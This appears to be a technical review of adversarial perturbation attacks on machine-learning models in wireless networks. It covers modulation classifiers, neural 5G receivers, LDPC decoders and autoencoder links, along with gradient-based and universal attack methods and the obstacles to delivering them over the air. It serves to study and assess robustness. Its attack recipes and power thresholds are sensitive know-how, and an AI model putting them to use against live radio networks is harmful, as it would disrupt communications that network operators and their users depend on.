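# Adversarial perturbations against machine-learning models in wireless networks, and whether they can be delivered over the air

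## How learned models are used in wireless networks and how a perturbation can reach them

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that an attacker computes and adds to the input of a trained machine-learning model to make the model give a wrong output. In the standard example, researchers changed a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon. Attackers can perturb radio signals in the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes QPSK for 16-QAM, both common transmission formats, after an attacker adds a little crafted interference.

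Engineers use neural networks in radio equipment to recognise signals, identify devices, estimate how the air has distorted a transmission and recover the data from it. Most published attacks on these networks add the perturbation to stored data by computer. A real attacker usually cannot edit the model's input and has only an antenna some distance away. The perturbation then has to arrive as a radio wave, on top of a signal whose start time and exact frequency the attacker does not control. A model that fails badly when a researcher edits its input may still be hard to disrupt by radio.

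### One packet, from transmitter to model

To send a packet of bits, a sensor's transmitter first modulates them, mapping each small group of bits to one amplitude and phase of a radio wave. Engineers draw each combination, called a symbol, as a point with two coordinates, in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q). QPSK has four points, so each symbol carries two bits. 16-QAM has sixteen points and carries four bits per symbol, but its points lie closer together, so noise more easily makes a receiver mistake one for another. Mobile networks and Wi-Fi also divide their band into many narrow subcarriers and send symbols on all of them at once, a technique called orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM).

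Part of the transmission carries no data. A packet usually opens with a preamble, a fixed sequence that lets the receiver find the start of the packet and synchronize with the transmitter. In LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system for sensors, every device sends the same preamble, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. A 5G transmitter also places known symbols, called pilots, among the data.

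On the way to the receiver the wave reflects off walls and vehicles, and several weakened, delayed copies arrive together. Engineers call the resulting change in strength and phase the channel. On a single subcarrier $k$ at time $t$ it amounts to one multiplication:

$$Y_{k,t} = H_{k,t}\,X_{k,t} + W_{k,t}$$

Here $X$ is the symbol that the transmitter sent, $H$ is the channel (a complex number that scales and rotates the symbol), $W$ is the noise, and $Y$ is the received symbol. The receiver records the incoming wave as a stream of number pairs, called IQ samples. It corrects the small difference between its own oscillator and the transmitter's, and in an OFDM system it separates the subcarriers. It then estimates the channel by dividing $Y$ by the known $X$ at the pilot positions, which gives a noisy value of $H$, and interpolating to the positions in between. Equalisation uses this estimate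 to undo the channel's effect on the data symbols. Finally, the receiver computes soft bits, which express how likely each bit is to be a one, and an error-correcting decoder recovers the packet from them.

Neural networks can be used at several points in this chain, and their position determines how much processing a perturbation has to survive. A modulation classifier, which identifies the scheme by which a signal carries its bits, sits near the start. A phone has little need for one because the wireless network tells it which modulation to expect, but spectrum monitors, eavesdroppers and other listeners without that information use one. The classifier's input can be very raw. In the public test set that Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) used in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, each input consists of only 128 I values and 128 Q values.

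Radio fingerprinting identifies a device from the slight distortions that its imperfect mixers, oscillators and amplifiers leave in its signal. The preamble suits this because all devices send the same one, so differences between preambles cannot come from the message. The LoRa system that Ma and colleagues built synchronises to the packet, corrects the frequency offset, extracts the preamble and converts it into a spectrogram that largely cancels the channel's effects. The neural network takes this spectrogram as its input.

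A neural receiver replaces more of the processing chain. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver*, tested one on a 5G uplink between two software-defined radios, which process signals in software. A network of about 435,000 parameters took in a grid of 612 subcarriers by 14 successive OFDM symbols, along with rough channel estimates from the pilots, and converted them directly into soft bits for the standard 5G decoder. The team had trained the network on 28,671 simulated channels from a digital model of the test corridor. At a corner without line of sight to the base station, it delivered 16.2 megabits per second, against 4.1 for a conventional receiver. A neural receiver trained on generic channel models reached only 2.4 at the same spot and delivered nothing at the far end of the corridor, where the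 conventional receiver still reached 3.4. Neural receivers can therefore do much better or much worse than the classical method, depending on how closely the training channels resemble the real ones. The test did not include an attack, but the receiver ran on real radios with standard 5G waveforms, so attacks on neural receivers no longer have to be confined to simulation.

### Products, trials and research in late 2026

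Software that classifies signals with machine learning is already sold commercially. DeepSig (2026) released version 4.0 of its OmniSIG software in July, with a new deep-learning model for detecting and classifying signals. The software's neural network works from raw IQ data, according to Microwaves & RF's *AI/ML Software Enhances Real-Time RF Situational Awareness*. DeepSig's *Real Time RF Data Classification and Identification at PCC5* describes the software's use in a US Army exercise.

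In mobile networks, the most advanced use of learned models is link adaptation, which means choosing from moment to moment how densely to pack bits given the state of the channel. In May, Ericsson (2026) and T-Mobile moved a neural network that does this into large-scale trials on live 5G traffic, and measured up to 15 percent more downlink throughput than with rule-based methods. The feature is part of a software subscription described in Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026), and the first parts of that subscription became available in the second quarter. SoftBank (2026) completed a trial of the same scheduler on its commercial network in August. One layer up, control programs adjust the settings of whole cells. Open RAN, an architecture for mobile networks, opens this layer to third-party programs. Advanced Television's *Samsung, KDDI validate AI-powered RAN optimisation on live 5G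 SA* (2026) describes a trial of such control that ran for several months on hundreds of cells in and around Tokyo and raised peak-hour downlink throughput by an average of 31 percent. All these throughput figures come from the companies themselves.

Learned channel estimation is at an earlier stage. Deutsche Telekom (2026) measured uplink gains of 10 to 15 percent in two laboratories, using Nokia's commercial 5G software and an AI model running in real time, but has yet to run the field trial. Nokia (2026) plans to pilot its AI radio platform at the end of 2026 and start selling it in 2027. In October, T-Mobile, Nokia and Nvidia made a call through a commercial cell site using that kind of equipment, but TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'* notes that they gave no figures on what the AI contributed.

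Standards matter because phones and base stations from different manufacturers have to work together. Release 19 from 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, specifies support for models that predict the channel, choose antenna beams and locate devices, according to *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). 3GPP is still studying the compression of channel reports, which needs one model in the phone and a matching one in the network. Its work on such two-sided models continues through 2027, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025).

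Neural receivers and radio fingerprinting are still mostly research topics. Besides the corridor test, there is work on a 5G testbed at ETH Zurich. Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues (2026) used it to collect uplink signals in a laboratory, on an office floor and outdoors, then fine-tuned neural receivers on those signals (*Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*). Ma and colleagues call fingerprinting an emerging technique. Radio links in which neural networks design the waveform at both ends are even further off, and RCR Wireless News' *AI-native air interfaces explained* describes their standardisation as unresolved.

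Ma and colleagues cite more attacks on modulation recognition than on any other wireless task, but the models now entering phone networks mostly predict channels and tune links. A result on a modulation classifier is therefore directly relevant to spectrum monitoring but applies to a 5G base station only by analogy.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model's output for the input $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input so as to raise the same number. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a constrained maximisation:

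$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

The attacker searches an allowed set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model most wrong. For images, $S$ usually limits the change to each pixel, but a limit on total power is more natural for radio. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore measure a perturbation by the length of its vector, whose square gives its energy. They also look for the weakest perturbation that changes the label.

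The cheapest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether a small increase in each input number would raise or lower the loss. FGSM takes a single step, moving every number by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

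Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, the FGSM step shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, because every change moves the sum in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With 256 inputs and weights of equal size, the crafted perturbation shifts the sum by $256\,\varepsilon m$, while random signs typically shift it by about $16\,\varepsilon m$. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

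Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients will probably not do much better than PGD, which has since been a standard strong test. Their evidence comes from small images, not radio signals.

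FGSM and PGD both need the exact input $x$. For a radio attacker that means knowing the victim's samples before they reach the receiver, then computing and transmitting a perturbation made for that packet alone. A universal perturbation avoids this. It is one fixed signal $v$, within the power limit, that changes the model's output $f$ for at least a chosen share $\rho$ of inputs:

$$\|v\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

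Ma and colleagues build $v$ up from zero by going through a set of sample signals. Whenever a signal plus the current $v$ still receives its original label, they add a small push toward the nearest decision boundary and check $v$ against the limit. They stop once enough of the samples are misclassified. Sadeghi and Larsson instead compute the gradient direction for each input in a set, stack these directions into a matrix, and take the direction they have most in common (the first principal component), scaled to the permitted power. For 50 inputs this took 0.3 seconds, against 20 to 30 seconds for an older iterative method. With either method, the attacker can compute the perturbation in advance and replay it. However, in the tests by Ma and colleagues, a universal perturbation needed more power than one made for the individual packet to reach the same success rate.

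### Power, and the difference from jamming

The usual measure of strength is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the perturbation $P_v$ over that of the legitimate signal $P_x$, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_v}{P_x}$$

Sadeghi and Larsson also use the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which compares the perturbation with the receiver's background noise. In decibels, PNR = PSR + SNR, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. For example, at an SNR of 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and at a PSR of −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. The PNR is then −10 + 10 = 0 dB, so the perturbation and the noise are equally strong. Sadeghi and Larsson consider a perturbation at or below this level nearly imperceptible. At an SNR of 20 dB, the same PSR would make the perturbation ten times as strong as the noise.

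A low-power perturbation can still be conspicuous. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, plotted a perturbation and found that the sign operation had given it a box shape, which was easy to see wherever the legitimate signal did not cover it.

PSR also refers to power at the receiver. If the attacker's signal loses 20 dB more on the way to the receiver than the legitimate transmitter's signal, a PSR of −10 dB requires the attacker to transmit ten times as much power as the legitimate transmitter. PSR values are comparable only when researchers measure them at the same point in the signal chain. Ma and colleagues add their perturbation to the finished spectrogram, so their PSR values do not translate directly into transmitter power.

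An ordinary jammer raises the noise until receivers within range can no longer recover the bits. An adversarial perturbation is shaped for one model's weak directions, and it can succeed while communication continues. Flowers and colleagues study a transmitter that wants its partner to decode the message and an eavesdropper's classifier to misjudge the modulation, so they measure both bit errors and classification accuracy. A shaped perturbation also needs less power than noise. When the perturbation was added directly to the input, FGSM at a PSR of −10 dB pushed their classifier's accuracy below random guessing, and Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more, about six times the power, to do the same. A neural receiver's errors are bit errors, so an attack on it disrupts communication as jamming does, and the lower power would be the main difference between them.

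### What the attacker knows, and where the perturbation enters

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and usually computes perturbations on a surrogate model trained to stand in for the target. This can work because different models often fail on the same perturbed inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues discuss. Papers define "black-box" differently. Ma and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who has neither the victim's model nor its data, and call partial knowledge grey-box. The black-box attacker in Sadeghi and Larsson's paper lacks the model but, as Flowers and colleagues read it, has the full training data. In other fields, an attacker can also send trial inputs to a model and observe its outputs. Adesina and colleagues point out that a wireless attacker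 generally cannot do this and has to infer the model's decisions from how the network behaves. The signals such an attacker uses to train a surrogate have also passed through a different channel from the signals the victim receives.

Knowledge of the model is only half of the matter. Flowers and colleagues separate attacks by the place where the perturbation joins the signal.

They call the first place direct access, where the attacker adds the perturbation at the model's input, inside the receiver. The signal has already passed through the channel and the receiver's own processing, so the attacker can know the exact samples and match the perturbation to them one by one, and nothing distorts it afterwards. This is the worst case for the model, but the attacker must first break into the receiver's signal processing, and an intruder with that much access may have simpler ways to do harm.

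In a "self-protect" attack, the legitimate transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, typically to hide from an eavesdropper. The transmitter knows its signal in advance, and the signal and perturbation leave the same antenna perfectly synchronized and pass through the same channel. Noise and the eavesdropper's timing and frequency errors still distort what the eavesdropper receives. The perturbation also reaches the intended receiver and can cause some bit errors there.

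The remaining case, which they name cover, has a separate transmitter send the perturbation, so that it meets the signal only at the receiving antenna. The authors had a helper in mind that shields small, low-powered devices from an eavesdropper, but a hostile transmitter near a base station faces the same geometry. On one subcarrier the received symbol becomes

$$Y = HX + GV + W$$

where $V$ is the attacker's symbol and $G$ the attacker's own channel, which differs from $H$ and which the attacker may not know. The attacker can know the preamble and often the pilots, since standards fix them, but not the data to come. Nor can the attacker count on matching the victim's start time, carrier frequency or phase, and a perturbation that depends on such a match may lose its effect. Flowers and colleagues judged this case the harder one and left it to future work.

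Evidence about attacks from a separate transmitter can be ranked by how much of the path from attacker to model a study includes. Direct-input experiments include none of it, but they show that a model has a weakness and how little power would exploit it under ideal conditions. Analysis of the channel and of unsynchronised clocks shows which perturbations could keep their shape in transit. Simulations add a mathematical channel between attacker and receiver, though they may assume the attacker knows that channel. Trace-driven simulations combine recordings of real signals with a computed attack, which lets researchers vary the misalignment step by step without transmitting anything. Hardware tests transmit from a second radio, and it matters a good deal whether the two radios shared a clock or a trigger. Attacks through network software reach a model by a different route, by altering the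 data that control programs receive. An attack on an operating network would rank highest. Defences need to be ranked the same way, because one that stops perturbations added by computer may face quite different ones over the air.

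## Experiments that add the perturbation directly to the model's input

Researchers first ran direct-input tests on modulation classifiers, then extended them to neural receivers, error-correcting decoders and radio links with a neural network at each end. These tests can mislead even when used only to assess the model. Omitting a filter can make an attack look stronger than it is, and a badly chosen loss function can make a model look too safe.

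### Modulation classifiers

Sadeghi and Larsson used a public dataset of 220,000 computer-generated signals. It covers 11 modulations, including QPSK and analogue AM and FM, at 20 signal-to-noise ratios between −20 and 18 dB. They trained a convolutional network called VT-CNN2 on half of the signals and tested it on the other half.

Sadeghi and Larsson's first attack looks for the weakest perturbation that changes the label, whereas the fast gradient method always uses all the permitted power. They try each of the 11 labels in turn. For each one, they compute the gradient direction that leads toward it, scale that direction to length one, and use bisection to find how far along it they must go to change the classifier's output. The search starts with the interval from zero to the maximum permitted length and tests the midpoint. If the classifier still gives the right label there, the midpoint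 becomes the new lower end of the interval; otherwise it becomes the new upper end. Ten tests narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the original range. The attacker keeps the shortest of the 11 perturbations.

With this method, VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal once the perturbation was about as strong as the background noise, at all three noise levels in the comparison. Its accuracy fell considerably even when the perturbation was at least ten times weaker than the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson say this result assumes that the attacker knows the exact input, knows the model, and lines up each element of the perturbation with the matching element of the signal.

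Their universal perturbation, which drops the first assumption, follows the direction that the gradients of $N$ sample signals have most in common. They first scale each gradient to length one, which gives a direction $n_i$. Without this step, the few signals with the steepest loss would dominate. A singular value decomposition of the stacked directions then yields the unit vector $v_1$ that agrees best with all of them together:

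$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (n_i \cdot v)^2$$

Sadeghi and Larsson justify this choice by intuition. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, derive nearly the same recipe mathematically, without scaling the gradients to length one. They assume that the loss is smooth, with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along a unit direction $v$ then raises the loss on input $i$ by at least

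$$\alpha\,(v \cdot q_i) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\alpha^2$$

where $q_i$ is the gradient at that input. The best distance is $\alpha = (v \cdot q_i)/\beta$, and it guarantees a gain of $(v \cdot q_i)^2/2\beta$. Averaged over all inputs, the guaranteed gain is proportional to the mean squared agreement between $v$ and the gradients, and the first principal direction maximises exactly that. The derivation lets $\alpha$ differ from input to input, even in sign, whereas a universal perturbation has one length and one sign. It therefore explains why this direction is a good candidate but does not prove that the finished perturbation will work.

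Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved VT-CNN2's accuracy at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB. Gaussian noise of the same power and a universal perturbation from an older iterative method both did far less damage. Sadeghi and Larsson also computed a universal perturbation on a surrogate, a fully connected network quite unlike VT-CNN2. It reduced VT-CNN2's accuracy about as much as a perturbation computed on VT-CNN2 itself, and shifting it in time barely weakened it.

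These signals went straight into the classifier, whereas a real receiver normally filters them first to remove whatever lies outside the signal's band. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this filtering in *Dual-Domain Constraints*. They trained a classifier on 26 modulations and perturbed its inputs at a PSR of −20 dB, a hundredth of the signal's power. Without a filter, four standard attacks changed the label in 92 to 98 percent of cases. With a filter 135 kHz wide, at a sampling rate of 200 kHz, they succeeded in 41 to 45 percent.

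The filter had removed only about a quarter to a third of the perturbation's power, so the part outside the signal's band had probably caused much of the attack's effect. Wen and colleagues then included the filter in the gradient calculation, which confined the perturbation to the signal's own band. This version succeeded in 93 percent of cases without the filter and 90 percent with it. Theirs is a self-protect attack, so aligning the perturbation with the signal is not a problem. The comparison still shows that results from adding a perturbation directly to the input can depend heavily on which stage of the receiver is treated as the input.

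### Neural receivers and vanishing gradients

The opposite error appeared in October 2026, when standard attacks made two neural receivers look robust. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) simulated a 5G uplink with one transmitting and two receiving antennas. The transmitter encoded each block of 1,392 data bits into 2,784 bits and sent them as QPSK symbols on 128 subcarriers over 14 successive OFDM symbols. One receiver, NeuralReceiver, had about 4.86 million parameters, and the other, a reduced version of DeepRx, had 0.64 million. A conventional decoder followed each receiver. The study measured damage by the block error rate, the share of blocks that still contained a wrong bit after decoding.

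The obvious attack backpropagates through the decoder and the neural network to compute how the final bit errors depend on the signal at the antennas. Saini and colleagues tried it with a single gradient step and with 100 steps of PGD. Both gave almost the same block error rates as Gaussian noise of equal power. None of the three had any visible effect up to a PSR of −8 dB, and nearly every block failed at 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the signal.

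The cause lay in the decoder. 5G data channels use low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which the transmitter adds extra bits so that certain small groups of bits always contain an even number of ones. The decoder works on soft bits in the form of log-likelihood ratios. The sign of such a number gives the likelier value of the bit, and its size gives the confidence. In every round the decoder predicts each bit from the other members of its group, updates the soft bits and starts again, here for ten rounds. It combines two soft bits $a$ and $b$ by the rule

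$$a \boxplus b = 2\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh(a/2)\,\tanh(b/2)\big)$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat, or saturated, at both ends. If $a = 2$ and $b = 10$, a fairly uncertain bit and a very certain one, the result is about 2. A small change in $a$ changes the result by almost the same amount, but a small change in $b$ changes it by only about 0.0003 times that amount. A confident soft bit therefore passes on hardly any gradient. Saini and colleagues ran their tests at a high signal-to-noise ratio, where most soft bits are confident from the start, and the small factors multiply over several rounds.

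They measured the decay by computing the gradient separately for the output of each round. For NeuralReceiver, the gradient's length fell from about $10^{-3}$ after the first round to about $10^{-7}$ after the fifth, the same value as for the complete decoder. For DeepRx, it fell to about $10^{-9}$ by the fourth round. PGD rescales every gradient to a fixed length, so a tiny gradient would do no harm if it still pointed in a useful direction. But 100 steps achieved no more than one, which suggests that it did not. Saturation in the decoder may not be the whole explanation, because the usual loss function also flattens when the decoder's output is confident and correct. These measurements do not separate the two effects.

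Saini and colleagues restored the attack with two replacement losses. One adds up the errors after every decoding round instead of only after the last. The early rounds still have usable gradients, and they dominate the sum. The other loss ignores the decoder altogether and works on the soft bits that enter it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\{0,\; m - s_j\,\ell_j\}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the soft bit, $s_j$ is +1 or −1 according to the bit's true value, and the margin $m$ was 2. A correct soft bit of size 5 adds nothing to the loss, a correct one of size 0.5 adds 1.5, and a wrong one of size 3 adds 5. The attacker raises this loss by making soft bits wrong or making wrong ones larger. The gradient does not pass through the decoder.

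Both losses made nearly every block fail at every power tested, down to −12 dB, as long as the perturbation met the same simulated channel for which Saini and colleagues had computed it. A real attacker would need to know that channel, the data and even the noise in advance. The team therefore also applied the finished perturbations to new channels:

| Receiver | Loss used to compute the perturbation | Block error rate at −12 dB | Block error rate at −4 dB |
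|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | Errors after every decoding round | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
| NeuralReceiver | Soft bits before the decoder | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | Errors after every decoding round | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | Soft bits before the decoder | 0.03 | 0.72 |

On new channels, perturbations made with the loss on soft bits caused half of NeuralReceiver's blocks to fail at a PSR of −10 dB. Gaussian noise had to reach −1.5 dB, about seven times the power, to do the same. Across both receivers and losses, the perturbations caused one to four orders of magnitude more block errors than the standard attacks, with the largest gap on DeepRx at −8 dB. The perturbations that carried over best to new channels had most of their power on the OFDM symbols that contain pilots. Saini and colleagues say these perturbations keep working because pilot positions stay the same whatever the channel.

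Machine-learning researchers call this kind of false reassurance gradient masking. The model is still vulnerable, but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to the weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and developed attacks that got around it. The LDPC decoder obstructed the standard attacks in the same way, although it wasn't designed as a defence. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, particularly when more steps bring no improvement and plain noise does equally well. To show robustness, the researchers would also have to try attacks that avoid the obstruction.

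The same caution applies to claims that classical decoders are safer than learned ones. Lei and colleagues attacked two learned decoders built on transformers, the type of network behind language models. On one LDPC code at 6 dB, PGD perturbations raised the failure rate of the first, ECCT, from one frame in 11,000 to one in 17. The same perturbations raised the failure rate of the other, CrossMPT, from one in 17,000 to one in 55. The failure rate of a classical decoder that uses the iterative method described above rose only from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000.

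But Lei and colleagues computed all these perturbations for ECCT and tested none designed for the classical decoder. Their result shows that the perturbations transfer poorly, but not how the classical decoder would perform against perturbations designed for it. The power level is also unclear, because their formula limits the perturbation's length to a thousandth of the received signal's, or a millionth of its power, while their text gives the limit as a thousandth of the signal's energy.

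### What a direct-input result implies for a radio attacker

A researcher can add by computer any signal that a transmitter can deliver to a receiver's antennas. If a model withstands the most damaging perturbation of a given power at the antennas, it also withstands every radio attacker limited to the same received power. A direct-input test can therefore give an upper bound on the danger, but only if its attack is close to the strongest possible, which is why gradient masking matters. A successful direct-input attack does not prove that anyone could deliver the damaging signal over the air.

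Saini and colleagues state that they add the perturbation at the receiver's antennas, leave out the channel between attacker and receiver, and assume perfect synchronisation in time and frequency. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the receiver model, not as a feasible over-the-air attack. Their simulated attacker also sets 3,584 complex numbers independently, half of them at each receiving antenna. An attacker with a single transmitting antenna could not do this, because the same waveform would reach both receiving antennas, altered only by the channel to each.

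### Transmitters and receivers trained together

In an autoencoder link, one neural network turns each message into a waveform and another recovers the message. The designers train the two networks together, with simulated noise between them. In a conventional link, engineers design the modulation and the code, and a neural network can at most replace parts of the receiver.

Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked a small autoencoder link that sends four bits as seven complex numbers. They built up a universal perturbation from zero, much as Ma and colleagues did, using only ten random messages plus noise as sample signals. The perturbation raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude and did more harm than Gaussian noise of equal power.

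Without an attack, this autoencoder performs about as well as a Hamming code with two-point modulation, a textbook scheme that also sends four bits in seven symbols. At a PSR of −6 dB, the textbook scheme performed better than the autoencoder, and the perturbation degraded it no more than noise did. But here too, the perturbation was derived from an autoencoder, not from an analysis of the Hamming code.

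*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, November 2026) shows that better searching still finds stronger perturbations for the same kind of link. It uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 candidate perturbations, some random and some computed from gradients. In each of 250 generations, the algorithm mixes and alters the candidates and keeps those that cause the most decoding errors. On the link with four bits and seven complex numbers, at a PSR of −2 dB, the best perturbation raised the block error rate to about 0.2, compared with 0.009 for Gaussian noise. On a smaller link at −6 dB, the rates were about 0.001 and 0.00001, respectively.

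The algorithm greatly overestimated the error rates its candidate perturbations would cause, because it tested each one with a single noise sample per message and so favoured those whose samples happened to produce errors. In one set of runs at −6 dB, the winning perturbations caused an average error rate of 68 percent during the search and 24 percent on fresh noise. Using more noise samples made the estimates more realistic but did not make the final perturbations stronger. An attacker can also do some damage without knowing the receiver's weights. When Ho and colleagues computed a perturbation on one autoencoder and applied it unchanged to four others, block error rates rose from about 0.025 to between 0.074 and 0.087, with the largest rise in the network whose structure differed most from the original.

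When the attacker has full knowledge of the receiver, Ho and colleagues assume that the attacker's signal lines up with the transmitter's, element by element. They call these results a benchmark and warn that timing errors, frequency offsets and channel-estimation errors may all weaken the attack.

*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) goes beyond adding a perturbation to the input by simulating a channel between each attacker and its target. A transmitter with 16 antennas sends four-bit messages, each spread over 16 time slots, to four single-antenna receivers. Four attackers, also with 16 antennas each, aim beams at different receivers. Part of each beam also reaches the other receivers, and the combined interference could reveal the attack.

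The attackers use two neural networks. One sets their transmit powers, up to 10 milliwatts, from the positions of the receivers. It learned to do so from 100,000 examples solved with a conventional optimisation method. The other takes the attack channel and the shape of the beam as input and generates a perturbation to suit them. During training it competes with a third network that is trained to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones, which pushes the perturbation network toward perturbations that leave the received waveform looking normal.

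Jiang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the receiver decodes the wrong message and the attacker's power stays within its computed limit. Of the six methods they compared, theirs had the highest success rate, varied least as channels changed, and produced the smallest difference between attacked and clean signals. Power control without the trained generator succeeded more often than the generator without power control, but it distorted the received signal more.

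The new method's clearest gain is in speed. It took 0.57 seconds on average to generate its perturbations, while three methods that compute new gradients for each signal took between 24 seconds and about an hour. Two other methods based on trained generators were as fast. Speed matters for an attacker whose channel keeps changing, but the generator needs an estimate of that channel as input. Jiang and colleagues also assume that all transmitters, receivers and attackers are synchronised. They chose such well-informed attackers to study the worst case.

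## What the radio path and unsynchronised clocks do to a perturbation

Before a model reads a perturbation from a separate radio, the channel, the oscillators, the delay and the noise have all changed it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, describe these changes in one formula, which they developed for RAFA, a hardware attack by an unsynchronised transmitter. If the attacker sends the complex number $v_i$ on subcarrier $i$, the perturbation that reaches the receiver is

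$$u_i = v_i \cdot h_i \cdot e^{j\varphi} \cdot e^{-j2\pi f_i \Delta t} + w_i$$

Multiplying a complex number by $e^{j\varphi}$ rotates it by the angle $\varphi$ without changing its magnitude. In the earlier equation $Y = HX + GV + W$, $G$ is the product $h_i\,e^{j\varphi}\,e^{-j2\pi f_i \Delta t}$. Writing its factors separately is useful because an attacker can learn some of them but not others.

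The channel $h_i$ differs in size and angle from one subcarrier to the next, and its angle is very sensitive to position. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving the attacker's antenna 3 centimetres closer along a direct path rotates the perturbation by almost a quarter of a circle.

The angle $\varphi$ comes from the oscillators. Two radios tuned to the same nominal frequency always differ a little, and a difference of $\Delta f$ rotates the attacker's signal by $2\pi\,\Delta f\,t$ relative to the victim's after a time $t$. The attacker knows neither $\Delta f$ nor when the packet begins, so Liu and colleagues treat $\varphi$ as a random angle, the same on all subcarriers. This assumes that the angle hardly changes while the receiver records one symbol. That is reasonable for Wi-Fi, where an offset of 7 kHz rotates the signal by only 10 degrees during a 4-microsecond symbol.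 A 5G symbol at the common subcarrier spacing of 30 kHz lasts about 36 microseconds, and the same offset rotates the signal by 90 degrees. If a neural receiver processes 14 such symbols at once, the perturbation would rotate three and a half times over that input.

Delaying a component at frequency $f_i$ by $\Delta t$ gives $e^{j2\pi f_i (t-\Delta t)}$, which is the undelayed wave multiplied by the delay factor $e^{-j2\pi f_i \Delta t}$. A delay therefore rotates the phase of each subcarrier by an angle proportional to its frequency. This holds only if the receiver's recording window contains a full period of the perturbation. OFDM transmitters ensure this for their own signals with a cyclic prefix, a copy of the end of each symbol placed in front of it. An attacker can get the same result by sending copies of the perturbation back to back. If the attacker sends a single copy and it arrives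 late, the perturbation is missing from the start of the window, and no phase factor can describe the result.

The noise $w_i$ does the least harm, because random changes mostly cancel in the model while those of an aligned perturbation add up.

### Three separate gaps in the attacker's knowledge

An attacker may not know the victim's signal or the channel to the receiver, and may not be synchronised with the victim. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

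FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation from the exact samples it will be added to, but a radio attacker cannot wait to hear those samples. The route from victim to attacker to receiver is never shorter than the direct route, so even an attacker who computed instantly could at best deliver the perturbation at the same time as the samples, and any computing time makes it late. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Undermining Deep Learning Based Channel Estimation via Adversarial Wireless Signal Fabrication*, call this approach almost impossible in real time. Even when the attacker knows the preambles and pilots in advance, it does not know how the victim's channel will change them before they reach the receiver.

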